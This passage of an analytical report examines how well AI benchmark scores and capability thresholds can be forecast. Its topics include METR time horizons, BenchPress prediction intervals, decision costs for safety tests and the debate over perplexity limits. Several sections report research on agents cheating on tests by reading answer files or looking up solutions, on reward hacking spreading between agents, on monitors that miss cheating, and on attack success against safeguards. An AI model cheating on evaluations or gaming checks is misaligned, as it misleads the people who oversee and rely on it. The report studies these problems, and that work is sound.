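With ten such tasks, each of which the model either always or never solves, the observed success rate would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. That is larger than the difference in expected success rate between a 16-hour and a 40-hour horizon. If the true horizon is 40 hours, the curve also crosses 50% beyond the longest task in the suite, so the estimated horizon depends on the curve's assumed shape.

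The problem got worse with the next model. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR judged the results consistent with progress roughly on trend, but did not publish a time horizon to check forecasts against.

### Forecasts for the rest of 2026

Other forecasts are based on trends over time. On 14 January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest at the end of the year would be 24 hours (median), with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher median because progress might have sped up (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered this forecast much too conservative.

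METR has since added longer tasks and published its updated results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is about 40 hours, which is Cotra's 80th percentile. A well-calibrated forecaster should see results at least that high about one time in five, so this result alone does not show that the range was too low.

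If a later frontier model has a horizon of about 40 hours, as the November figure indicates, a forecast of 87 hours for Mythos Preview in April looks much too high, and even 40 looks doubtful. This evidence is indirect because the two models come from different companies and METR changed its tasks in between.

Other forecasters have used the Epoch index to extend METR's chart past the old ceiling. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites one such estimate, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest models on 1 September. This looks high even by METR's own trend, since doubling every 3.6 months from 3.1 hours in March would give roughly 9 hours.

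Naam objects that 26.7 hours is 133 times the 80% horizon of about 12 minutes that OpenAI's data imply for its own research work. That comparison mainly shows how much harder real research is for models than METR's well-specified tasks. It doesn't test whether an index can predict METR's results, since an index could predict them perfectly and still be of little use for predicting how models perform on work inside OpenAI.

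### How much can so few cases prove?

Only four of the targets in the table have a numerical result: the 50% horizons of Opus 4.6, Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview. Suppose a forecast succeeds if it is within a factor of 1.5 of the corrected result. Then the February forecaster succeeded on Opus and Codex but failed on Gemini, and the consultant failed on Mythos Preview. If these were four independent trials of one method, two successes would be compatible with a long-run success rate from 7% to 93%.

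The forecasts are not independent, because the three from February come from one person's index and share the same older models. Replacing the consultant's forecast with Donahue's would raise the count to three out of four, so the score also depends on whose forecast is included. Four targets are enough to show that forecasts from lines that fit the older models very well can miss by 40% to 80%. Estimating how often this happens would take dozens of forecasts, each with a stated interval and a target that METR can measure.

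## Which predictions can be trusted, and which evaluations resist prediction?

BenchPress's typical error is about 40 times as large for the hardest model to predict as for the easiest, so its overall median error of 4.6 points is a poor guide to any single prediction. A forecaster needs a way to tell which predictions are reliable before anyone runs the benchmark.

### What makes a score easier to predict

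Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 factors that might affect prediction error, seven of them properties of the benchmark and nine of the model. They could only observe some factors, such as a model's size, so they checked whether errors rose or fell with the factor. They could change others. To test the effect of a closely related benchmark, for example, they predicted the same scores with and without it and checked whether the error consistently rose or fell.

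They accepted a factor only if chance alone would produce so strong a result less than once in a hundred tests, for both the absolute and the percentage error. Eight factors passed:

| Factor | Predictions are more accurate when | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of scores on the benchmark | Models' scores lie close together | Compared benchmarks |
| Known scores on the benchmark | Many models have taken it | Removed three-quarters of them |
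| Closely related benchmark | The table contains one | Removed all with a correlation of at least 0.85 |
| Type of model | It is a reasoning model | Compared models |
| Strength of the model | Its scores are high | Compared models |
| Similar model | The table contains one | Removed all with a correlation of at least 0.95 |
| Known scores for the model | It has many | Hid three-quarters of them instead of half |
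| Age of the other models | They are recent | Used the middle third by release date instead of the oldest |

Testing sixteen factors against two error measures makes 32 tests, so a false positive would not be surprising. But all eight factors also passed a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests.

The five factors that the researchers tested by removing data have the best support, because each comparison uses the same target scores. Removing any data could increase the error, but removing all the benchmarks in the target's category had no clear effect. A maths benchmark is apparently easy to predict if scores on some other benchmark track it closely, whether or not that benchmark is about maths. The other three factors may overlap. For example, reasoning models tend to be strong, so a model's type and strength may be partly the same factor.

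A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that a factor is irrelevant. Only 25 of the models have a published size, which is a small sample for detecting an effect. The effect of removing other models from the same developer narrowly missed the significance threshold for percentage errors (p = 0.011), so including those models may improve predictions a little.

A prediction can have a small error just because models' scores on a benchmark are close together. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, guessing the average for every model gives a median error of about 2 points but doesn't show which model is better.

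### A risk score for each prediction

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used these results to build an estimator of how far off each prediction is likely to be. It combines two kinds of evidence:

1. **Disagreement among methods.** Three versions of BenchPress with different penalties and 12 other methods predict the same score. Eight numbers describe how far apart the predictions are.
2. **Support in the table.** Eight more numbers describe the data behind the prediction. They include how many scores the model and the benchmark have, how widely the benchmark's scores vary, and how strongly the most similar model and the most closely related benchmark correlate with the target.

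A small neural network learns from hidden scores to predict the size of the error from these 16 numbers. Its output is the risk score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos then checked it on other hidden scores by keeping only the predictions with the lowest risk:

| Predictions kept | Median absolute error |
|---|---|
| All | 4.6 |
| Safest 60% | 3.1 |
| Safest 40% | 2.5 |
| Safest 20% | 1.8 |

The ranking clearly works on this table. But the figure of 1.8 points has no baseline, and some of the safest predictions may be for benchmarks on which all models score about the same. A useful baseline would be how accurately each benchmark's average predicts the same fifth of the scores.

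Agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it appears. Nine of the 12 alternatives are matrix-completion methods closely related to BenchPress, and all of them use the same scores. If a developer has published inflated results for a model, every method's predictions for that model will be too high, yet they may still agree.

The estimator also does not account for how many models have scores on both the target benchmark and the benchmark most correlated with it. A correlation of 0.97 from five models therefore counts as much as one from 50, although high correlations from five models often arise by chance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos left out the number of shared models because removing most of the shared scores had no clear effect on the error. A cautious forecaster can still check that number by hand.

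### From a risk score to an interval

A prediction interval is more useful than a risk score because it is in score points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculate theirs with conformal prediction, which uses the errors on hidden scores to set the width:

1. Hide some known scores, predict them, and calculate a risk score for each prediction.
2. Divide each absolute error by its risk score.
3. Find the value q that 90% of these ratios stay below.
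4. For a new prediction ŝ with risk score r, use the interval from ŝ − qr to ŝ + qr.

If q is 2.5 and the prediction is 60%, a risk score of 3 gives an interval from 52.5% to 67.5%, and a risk score of 8 gives one from 40% to 80%. To keep the test fair, the ratios always come from different hidden scores than the ones being tested.

The method works because a new score's ratio has about a 90% chance of being below q if that score resembles the hidden ones. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve. Even a poor risk score gives the right overall coverage (the share of true scores inside their intervals), but it makes the intervals wider than necessary.

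BenchPress's 90% intervals are about 27 points wide, so a forecast of 60% typically comes with a range from 46.5% to 73.5%. The intervals are based on both disagreement and support in the table. Combining the two narrows the intervals only slightly, since disagreement alone gives a width of 27.4 points and support alone gives 29.2.

On a bell curve, the median absolute error is 0.674 standard deviations, so a median of 4.6 points implies a standard deviation of 6.8 points. 90% of errors would then fall within 1.645 standard deviations, or 11.2 points, in either direction.

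| Coverage | Width if errors followed a bell curve | BenchPress's width | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17.5 | 19.6 | 12% |
| 90% | 22.4 | 27.0 | 20% |
| 95% | 26.7 | 35.4 | 33% |

The difference grows with coverage because large errors are more common than under a bell curve with the same median. Roughly one prediction in ten misses by more than 13 points, and one in twenty by more than 17.

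### Why coverage can fail for a new model

The argument for conformal intervals depends on the assumption that the new score could just as well have been one of the hidden ones. This is nearly true when researchers hide scores at random, but not when the score belongs to a new frontier model, which may be stronger than every model in the table and unlike any of them.

If errors follow a bell curve and are 1.5 times as large for a new model as the risk scores imply, a 90% interval contains the true score only about 73% of the time. An increase of this size is realistic, since in Zhang and colleagues' comparison the error of item response theory rose from 3.5 to 5.1 points when the new models were stronger than all the old ones. The risk score can compensate by widening the intervals for a model that has few scores or no close relative, but only to the extent that the network learned to do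 so from the hidden scores.

Prediction intervals that contain 90% of true scores overall can contain 95% for familiar models and 70% for unusual ones. Misses also tend to cluster within a model. If a company trains a model in a new way, most of that model's true scores may fall outside their intervals, so 20 intervals for one model are much weaker evidence than 20 intervals for 20 models.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by calibrating on past releases. They would predict each model's scores using only older models, calculate the ratios of error to risk, and take q from those ratios. But there are few releases to calibrate on. BenchPress's test by release date had 27 models, and errors for the same model are correlated, so the 90th percentile of the ratios would depend heavily on the two or three worst-predicted models. Calibrating on models released before the first reasoning models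 also could not have shown how wide the intervals for those first reasoning models needed to be.

### When the known scores are misleading

An interval is also reliable only if the scores in the table measure what they appear to. They may not, for example because developers choose which scores to publish. Suppose a model's scores on ten equally hard benchmarks vary around its average with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the developer publishes only the best five. On average, the published scores will be about 3.7 points above the model's true average and the unpublished ones about 3.7 points below it, so predicting the missing scores from the average of the published ones gives forecasts about 7 points too high.

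Differences in settings add further error. Scores can shift by a few points between runs or harnesses, but a harness sometimes has a far larger effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets it carry forward notes it selects, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its reasoning between requests. A typical 90% interval from BenchPress is too narrow to contain both scores, so a forecast for such a benchmark has to specify the harness.

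Cheating inflates some scores. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information that the test's designers did not intend it to have. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited all 1,518 runs in a study of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With an ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some looked up published solutions online, and others read the answer files in the test's own software.

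Cheating inflated some models' pass rates as much as fivefold but did not affect all models equally, so it changed the apparent differences between models as well as making the benchmark look easier. A forecaster who uses the recorded scores will overestimate how well the models that cheat most will do on any benchmark where cheating is impossible. Instructions forbidding cheating helped, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt.

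Scores can also be too low, because a model that refuses a question gets no credit even if it knows the answer. OpenAI acknowledges this in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, according to the LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next*. The post argues that a few large jumps in the model's biology results probably come from the way OpenAI adjusted for refusals.

### What Epoch AI does about it

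Epoch AI reduces selective reporting by running some benchmarks itself and taking others from independent leaderboards, which publish unflattering results too. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the index, of which 13 come from Epoch AI's own runs, 32 from outside leaderboards and 14 from developers' reports. Nearly all of those 14 are older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, so developers' choices about what to report should have little effect on a recent model's index score.

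Epoch AI also rescales scores so that 0 corresponds to random guessing and 1 to the highest achievable score. On a multiple-choice test with four options, for example, a score of 85% becomes (85 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 80%. In the first version of FrontierMath, 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers had faults. The highest achievable score on those tiers is therefore 57%, and a score of 40% becomes 70%. This rescaling makes forecasts less likely to exceed the highest achievable score.

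Epoch AI takes a model's highest score across settings, which favours models that have been run in many settings. If four settings are equally good and each result has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest result is about 2 points too high on average.

Training towards particular benchmarks is a bigger problem. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index overestimates models optimised in this way. Running the tests independently doesn't help, because the model really does get the high scores, and the errors appear in the forecasts for other benchmarks. If specialised training adds 10 points on two of five probe benchmarks, the average of the five rises by 4 points, and the predicted scores on all other benchmarks rise by roughly as much. Publishing a fixed list of probes could make this worse by giving developers a reason to concentrate on them.

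### Benchmarks with no close relative

Even accurate scores are little help if no other benchmark tracks the target. This is unusual in BenchPress's table, where the median benchmark has a correlation of 0.97 with its best predictor. Zeng and Papailiopoulos list the five benchmarks with the weakest best predictors:

| Benchmark | Best predictor | Correlation | Median error of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
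| Safety tests from the OLMES suite | HumanEval (coding) | 0.62 | 5.8 |
| MRCR v1 (long context) | SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.68 | 4.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | GraphWalks (long context) | −0.79 | 2.8 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 (reading documents) | GDPval (professional work) | 0.82 | 2.4 |
| ComplexFuncBench (using software functions) | tau-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.85 | 11.4 |

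A correlation of 0.62 explains only 38% of the variance in the safety scores. There is also no obvious reason why a coding test should predict safety, or why models that do better with long texts should do worse on medical conversations. With so many possible predictors and so few shared models, some of these correlations are probably due to chance.

The safety suite, MRCR v1 and OmniDocBench are also among the five benchmarks that contribute least to BenchPress's first component, general capability. Knowing that a model is generally capable therefore helps less in predicting its scores on these tests than on most others.

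A prediction can be poor even when its error in points is small. The fitted line for OmniDocBench has a median error of only 2.4 points, but its median percentage error is 132%. A forecaster who looked only at the error in points would rank OmniDocBench among the easier benchmarks to predict.

A score can also be hard to predict because the test is small. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model's score is how often it prefers the same proposal as the researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

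TASTE has only 92 pairs, so a score of 60% has a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%, and guessing would give 50%. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how often a model agrees with researchers in general would miss its score on these pairs by a median of about 3 points. The correct answers are also human preferences, so a low score could mean that a model has different preferences rather than poor judgement.

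### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Most benchmarks in these tables measure capability, or what a model can do when it tries to complete a task. Others measure behaviour, or what it tends to do when it has a choice. A model that can find a loophole in a test may not use it, and developers can change how often it uses loopholes without making it more or less capable.

Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One benchmark in the tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaging results over 25 scenarios for 20 models. Two leading models differed tenfold, with GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Claude Fable 5.2, also a leading model, cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж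 конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

The usual measure of error would not show this. Predicting 4% for all three models gives errors of 3.2, 0.1 and 4.0 points. The median, 3.2, is lower than BenchPress's 4.6, even though the prediction does not distinguish between the models. For rare behaviour, the ratio between the predicted and true rates is a better test.

The developer seems to matter more for cheating than for capability. InternetUA reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. But the developer alone doesn't always predict a model's rate. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which came out six days before Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, the highest rate of any model tested.

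An average over scenarios also doesn't show which scenarios the cheating happens in. A rate of 8% could mean that a model cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. These two models would behave very differently in a new scenario.

Experiments with groups of agents show that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on its situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six frontier models, with about 20,000 agents in all. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The models were the same in both cases, so one number per model cannot predict both rates, and a forecast of behaviour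 has to take the situation into account as well.

Measuring behaviour is also harder than grading answers. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the scope of the task. It uses a language model as a monitor to search the records of each run for cheating, and treats its reported rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. If two models cheat equally often, but the monitor catches 80% of one model's cheating and 40% of the other's, the first will appear to cheat twice as often.

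Developers can also change a model's behaviour shortly before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model refuses to help people evade screening for dangerous biological material. With OpenAI's external filters off, an early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. SecureBio completed the whole assessment in under three weeks. The versions it compared shared the same underlying model, so capability scores could not have predicted the change, and even an earlier result on the same test would have been misleading.

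None of this makes behaviour unpredictable in principle. Results on one behaviour may help to predict another, just as scores on one maths test help to predict scores on another. Cawley (2026) reports an argument of this kind in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about higher-stakes situations. Vaid's experimental results give this idea some support, since seeing a successful cheat made agents more likely to cheat on a new problem (70%, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one).

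Gray Swan's results contain a similar hint. The other two columns show how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with weapons.

| Model | Cheating | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The order is the same in every column, but three models are far too few to establish a pattern, and two of them come from the same developer. Gray Swan has tested 54 models on each weapons benchmark and 20 on cheating. Researchers could hide some of those results and try to predict them from the rest, with and without capability scores.

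## How accurate must a forecast be to support a decision?

The accuracy a forecast needs depends on how close it is to the score at which the decision would change, and on how much harm a mistake would do. Someone who needs a model that scores above 40% can rely on a forecast of 70%, even if it could be off by 15 points. With the same margin of error, forecasts of 70% and 71% give almost no help in choosing between two models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos aim to predict a model's score only roughly, which they consider enough for deciding whether to run a benchmark.

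### Choosing between models

A buyer choosing between two models mainly needs to know which one would score higher. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid scores as in their main test, filled the gaps with BenchPress's predictions, and checked whether pairs of models were still in the right order on each benchmark. They counted only pairs with at least one predicted score.

| Smallest gap between true scores | Pairs compared | Correct order |
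|---|---|---|
| Any gap above zero | 589,830 | 83.8% |
| 1 point | 561,283 | 86.3% |
| 2 points | 531,498 | 88.0% |
| 5 points | 454,090 | 92.1% |

The 92.1% accuracy covers all pairs at least five points apart, many of which are much further apart. Subtracting one row from another suggests that BenchPress gets pairs less than five points apart right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This estimate is only approximate because the accuracies are medians across benchmarks.

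We can estimate how accuracy changes with the gap by assuming that prediction errors follow a bell curve and that the errors for two models are independent. BenchPress's median error of 4.6 points then corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

| True gap in points | Correct order, one score predicted | Correct order, both predicted | Average loss in points, both predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
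| 2 | 62% | 58% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 77% | 70% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 93% | 85% | 1.5 |
| 20 | Over 99% | 98% | 0.4 |

The last column is the gap times the chance of picking the weaker model. It never exceeds about 1.6 points because the models easiest to confuse have nearly equal scores. A buyer who would lose little by getting a slightly weaker model can therefore use these forecasts without worrying much about the 83.8%.

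Finding the best models is harder than telling which of two is better. For each benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared the top tenth of models in the completed table with the true top tenth. The typical overlap was 72.4%, rising to 79.3% for the top fifth and 83.9% for the top 30%. A top tenth is usually only two or three models, so one wrong entry lowers the overlap a lot. The completed table also still contained some true scores, which raised the overlap, so a shortlist made entirely from predictions would probably be worse.

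Picking the model with the highest forecast also introduces a bias. If five models would all score 70%, and their forecasts are individually unbiased with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 6.8 points, the highest forecast will be about 78% on average. The chosen model will probably score lower than the buyer expects. It is safer to use forecasts to draw up a generous shortlist and then run the benchmark on those models.

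The best probe benchmarks for ranking models also differ from the best ones for predicting scores. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos selected probes to correctly order pairs of models at least five points apart, the first five were GPQA Diamond, the web-browsing test BrowseComp, the Codeforces rating, the reading test DROP and ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on a screen. GPQA Diamond alone ordered 78.9% of pairs correctly, five probes 86.3% and ten 88.9%. Ten probes chosen only from cheap benchmarks reached 86.2%. Like the 3.93-point error, these figures are probably too favourable, because they count the probes' own scores and come from the data used to select the probes.

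Developers face a version of this decision many times before a release, when they compare training settings and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). Zeng and Papailiopoulos give this as one reason to predict scores. But two checkpoints may differ by only a point or two, and BenchPress's table contains released models. Forecasts for two checkpoints of the same model would probably share much of their error, which would make the comparison more accurate than the table above implies. Measuring how much more accurate would require a test on checkpoints.

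### Skipping a costly test

A test is worth paying for only if its result could change what someone does. Suppose a forecaster would make the wrong decision with probability p by relying on the forecast, and that the wrong decision would cost L. The expected loss from skipping the test is p × L. If the test costs C and would settle the matter, it is worth running when

p × L > C.

This is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information.

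Suppose a company wants an agent to reproduce research results. It knows model A's score on PaperBench but has only a forecast for model B, which gives B a 15% chance of being better. Running PaperBench on B would cost about $9,500. If choosing the wrong model would cost the company $20,000, the expected loss from choosing A on the forecast alone is $3,000, so the run isn't worth paying for. If the wrong choice would cost $100,000, the expected loss is $15,000 and the run is worth paying for. The run breaks even when the wrong choice would cost about $63,000.

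Some doubt remains even after a real test. If the run cuts the chance of a wrong choice from 15% to 5%, a reduction of only 10 percentage points, the break-even point rises to $95,000. The run also takes time, and for a slow evaluation the delay can matter more than the bill. Forecasting saves little when a benchmark is cheap to run. The cheapest GAIA run costs $7.80, so if it eliminated a 15% chance of error, it would pay for itself if a wrong decision would cost more than $52.

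Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggest trusting the predictions that BenchPress's risk score rates safest and running the benchmark for the others. The risk score estimates the size of the error, but whether a test is needed also depends on the stakes and on how far the forecast is from the decision threshold. Suppose a buyer needs a score of at least 60%. A forecast of 20% with a standard deviation of 8 points needs no test, because the model would have to beat its forecast by five standard deviations. A forecast of 59% with a standard deviation of 2 points is four times as accurate but may still need checking, because there is a 31% chance that the model qualifies.

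### Judging whether a model has crossed a safety threshold

Suppose a developer will add safeguards to any model that scores 60 or more on a test of a dangerous capability. The forecast for a new model is 50, with a 90% interval of plus or minus 13.5 points, which is typical for BenchPress. If errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is 13.5/1.645, or about 8.2 points. The threshold is 1.22 standard deviations above the forecast, so the model has about an 11% chance of reaching it.

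If the test costs $5,000 and the model has an 11% chance of scoring above the threshold, the test is worth running when failing to detect such a score would cost more than $5,000/0.11, or about $45,000. An unnoticed dangerous capability could easily cost far more than that, so the developer should run the test even though the forecast is 10 points below the threshold and probably on the correct side of it.

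A forecast that is too uncertain to justify releasing a model without safeguards may still be good enough to justify adding them without running the test, because the two possible mistakes usually have unequal costs. Suppose the forecast gives an 11% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, a missed crossing would cost $1 million, and unnecessary safeguards would cost $200,000. Releasing the model without safeguards then has an expected cost of $110,000 (11% of $1 million), and adding them has an expected cost of $178,000 (89% of $200,000). A test that settles the question is therefore worth up to $110,000. But if the safeguards would cost only $3,000, the developer should add them and skip the $5,000 test.

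Large forecast errors strengthen the case for testing. BenchPress's typical 80%, 90% and 95% intervals extend 9.8, 13.5 and 17.7 points from the forecast. If errors in both directions are equally common, 10%, 5% and 2.5% of true scores lie above these intervals. The table compares these figures with a bell curve that has the same median error as BenchPress.

| Distance from forecast to threshold | Chance of crossing, from BenchPress's intervals | Chance of crossing, bell curve with a median error of 4.6 | Loss at which a $5,000 test pays, from the intervals |
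|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 points | 10% | 7.5% | $50,000 |
| 13.5 points | 5% | 2.4% | $100,000 |
| 17.7 points | 2.5% | 0.5% | $200,000 |

When the forecast is 17.7 points from the threshold, a forecaster who knew only the median error would put the chance of a crossing at a fifth of its actual value. They would skip the test unless a missed crossing cost more than about $1.1 million.

If errors are 1.5 times as large for a new frontier model, the chance of crossing in the original example rises from 11% to 21%, and the break-even loss falls to $24,000. If the forecast is also systematically too low, the chance is higher still.

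The overall risk grows with each test a developer skips. If a model had an 11% chance of crossing each of 20 thresholds, and the forecast errors were independent, it would have about a 90% chance of crossing at least one. Errors for the same model tend to go in the same direction, which makes it more likely that the model crosses no thresholds, but also more likely that it crosses several at once.

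For very large losses, the rule requires probabilities too low to estimate from current data. If a missed crossing would cost $10 million, a developer can skip a $5,000 test only if the chance of a crossing is below 1 in 2,000. The 84 models in BenchPress's filtered May table are too few to establish that a forecast error of a given size occurs less than once in 2,000 releases. For losses this large, a forecast can justify skipping a test only if the model is so weak that a crossing can be ruled out for other reasons.

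### Tracking progress

Someone tracking the overall pace of AI progress can tolerate errors in individual scores, because many of them cancel out in an average. Indexes that combine many benchmarks suit this purpose. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, a 3-point error for one model equals about 11 weeks of progress.

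Estimates of the rate of progress are much less precise over shorter periods. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for OpenAI's o1 and o3 are each about 3 points wide. If two such models came out a year apart and the later one scored 14 points higher, the 90% interval for the rate of progress would run from about 12 to 16 points a year, assuming independent errors. If they came out three months apart and showed the same rate, the interval would run from about 5 to 23, which is too wide to distinguish 14 points a year from 6, as a year of results could.

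Anthropic uses its own version of the index internally. According to the third-party reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced it in the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks. This is also a form of triage, because with the index Anthropic doesn't have to run every test on every model and can see which benchmarks have become too easy to be informative.

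According to the same site's page on *Epoch AI*, the internal version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have scores on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so Anthropic's numbers are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic can use its numbers to compare its own models, but a limit shared by several companies would need a common version.

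### Perplexity as a limit on progress

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about a different metric, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average of −ln(probability) for the tokens that actually follow, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8.

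*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the company's internal measurements and argues that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. It proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

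Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage when it learns to predict text. But Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss, because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

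Models with similar pretraining loss can differ greatly in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. If those scores are on Epoch AI's scale, the difference is slightly larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's chart shows little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A regulator who tracked only pretraining loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

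In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He fitted a linear formula to 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula predicts each model's Epoch index from its release date and the log-perplexity of the pretrained model it was built on, and it explains 90% of the variance. At a fixed perplexity, the index still rises by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. Capping perplexity could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to closed models. Ivanov is not sure that it does, particularly if a cap led companies to put all their effort into other kinds of training.

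Kaplan's reply raises the same concern about incentives. According to Lorica's summary, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would give them time to find better training methods. The 52% figure is for a period without a limit, so it may underestimate how fast models would improve under a limit.

Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 500. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens, its loss per token is 2.0 and its perplexity is 7.4. If the other splits it into 200 longer tokens, its loss per token is 2.5 and its perplexity is 12.2. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference, and Ivanov used a measure that doesn't depend on how a model splits text. The choice of test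 text could still favour one company, because training data differ and a model trained mostly on code will predict code well. In Ivanov's data, though, the estimate hardly changed between web text, code and other material.

A limit on perplexity also gives developers a reason to make a model's perplexity look worse than the model is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model gives any word containing a Z a probability of zero, and since −ln(0) is infinite, one such word in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. The example is deliberately silly, but subtler versions might be hard to detect. Larsen and colleagues nevertheless think a limit would be better than nothing and could be one part of a good set of measures.

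Kaplan and Pachocki largely agree that, within one company with a stable training method, loss can give an early indication of how strong the next model will be. A binding limit requires the relationship between loss and capability to hold for every company, even when companies try to get around the limit.

### Do the units of an index mean anything?

Another objection to using a limit or a trend on a capability index is that the index's units have no fixed meaning. GPT-5 was at 2.65 on the index's original scale and is at 150 on the current one. Epoch AI agrees that the scale is arbitrary and that a value on its own is meaningless, but says that comparisons between models are still meaningful. The scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. A change in a trend's slope would therefore show that progress has sped up or slowed down, although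 the slope itself has no meaning.

This answers the simplest form of the objection. Temperatures in Celsius also have an arbitrary zero and unit, yet a rise of 20 degrees is still larger than a rise of 10. Epoch AI does not claim that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet because 150 is 15% more than 130, which would be a mistake.

The method assumes that a model's score rises with its capability along a particular S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1 on the original scale, this means that going from 50% to 73% and going from 73% to 88% both count as one unit of capability. If the curve were instead p = 1 − exp(−eˣ), which is S-shaped but not symmetrical, the first step would be about a third larger than the second. Data from many benchmarks can help to decide between curves, but only by assuming that all the benchmarks have a curve of the same shape.

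Without that assumption, only the order of the models is certain. Suppose three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. Replacing each capability by its cube gives 1, 8 and 27. If we redraw every benchmark's curve to match, the predicted scores stay the same, but progress that looked steady seems to be accelerating.

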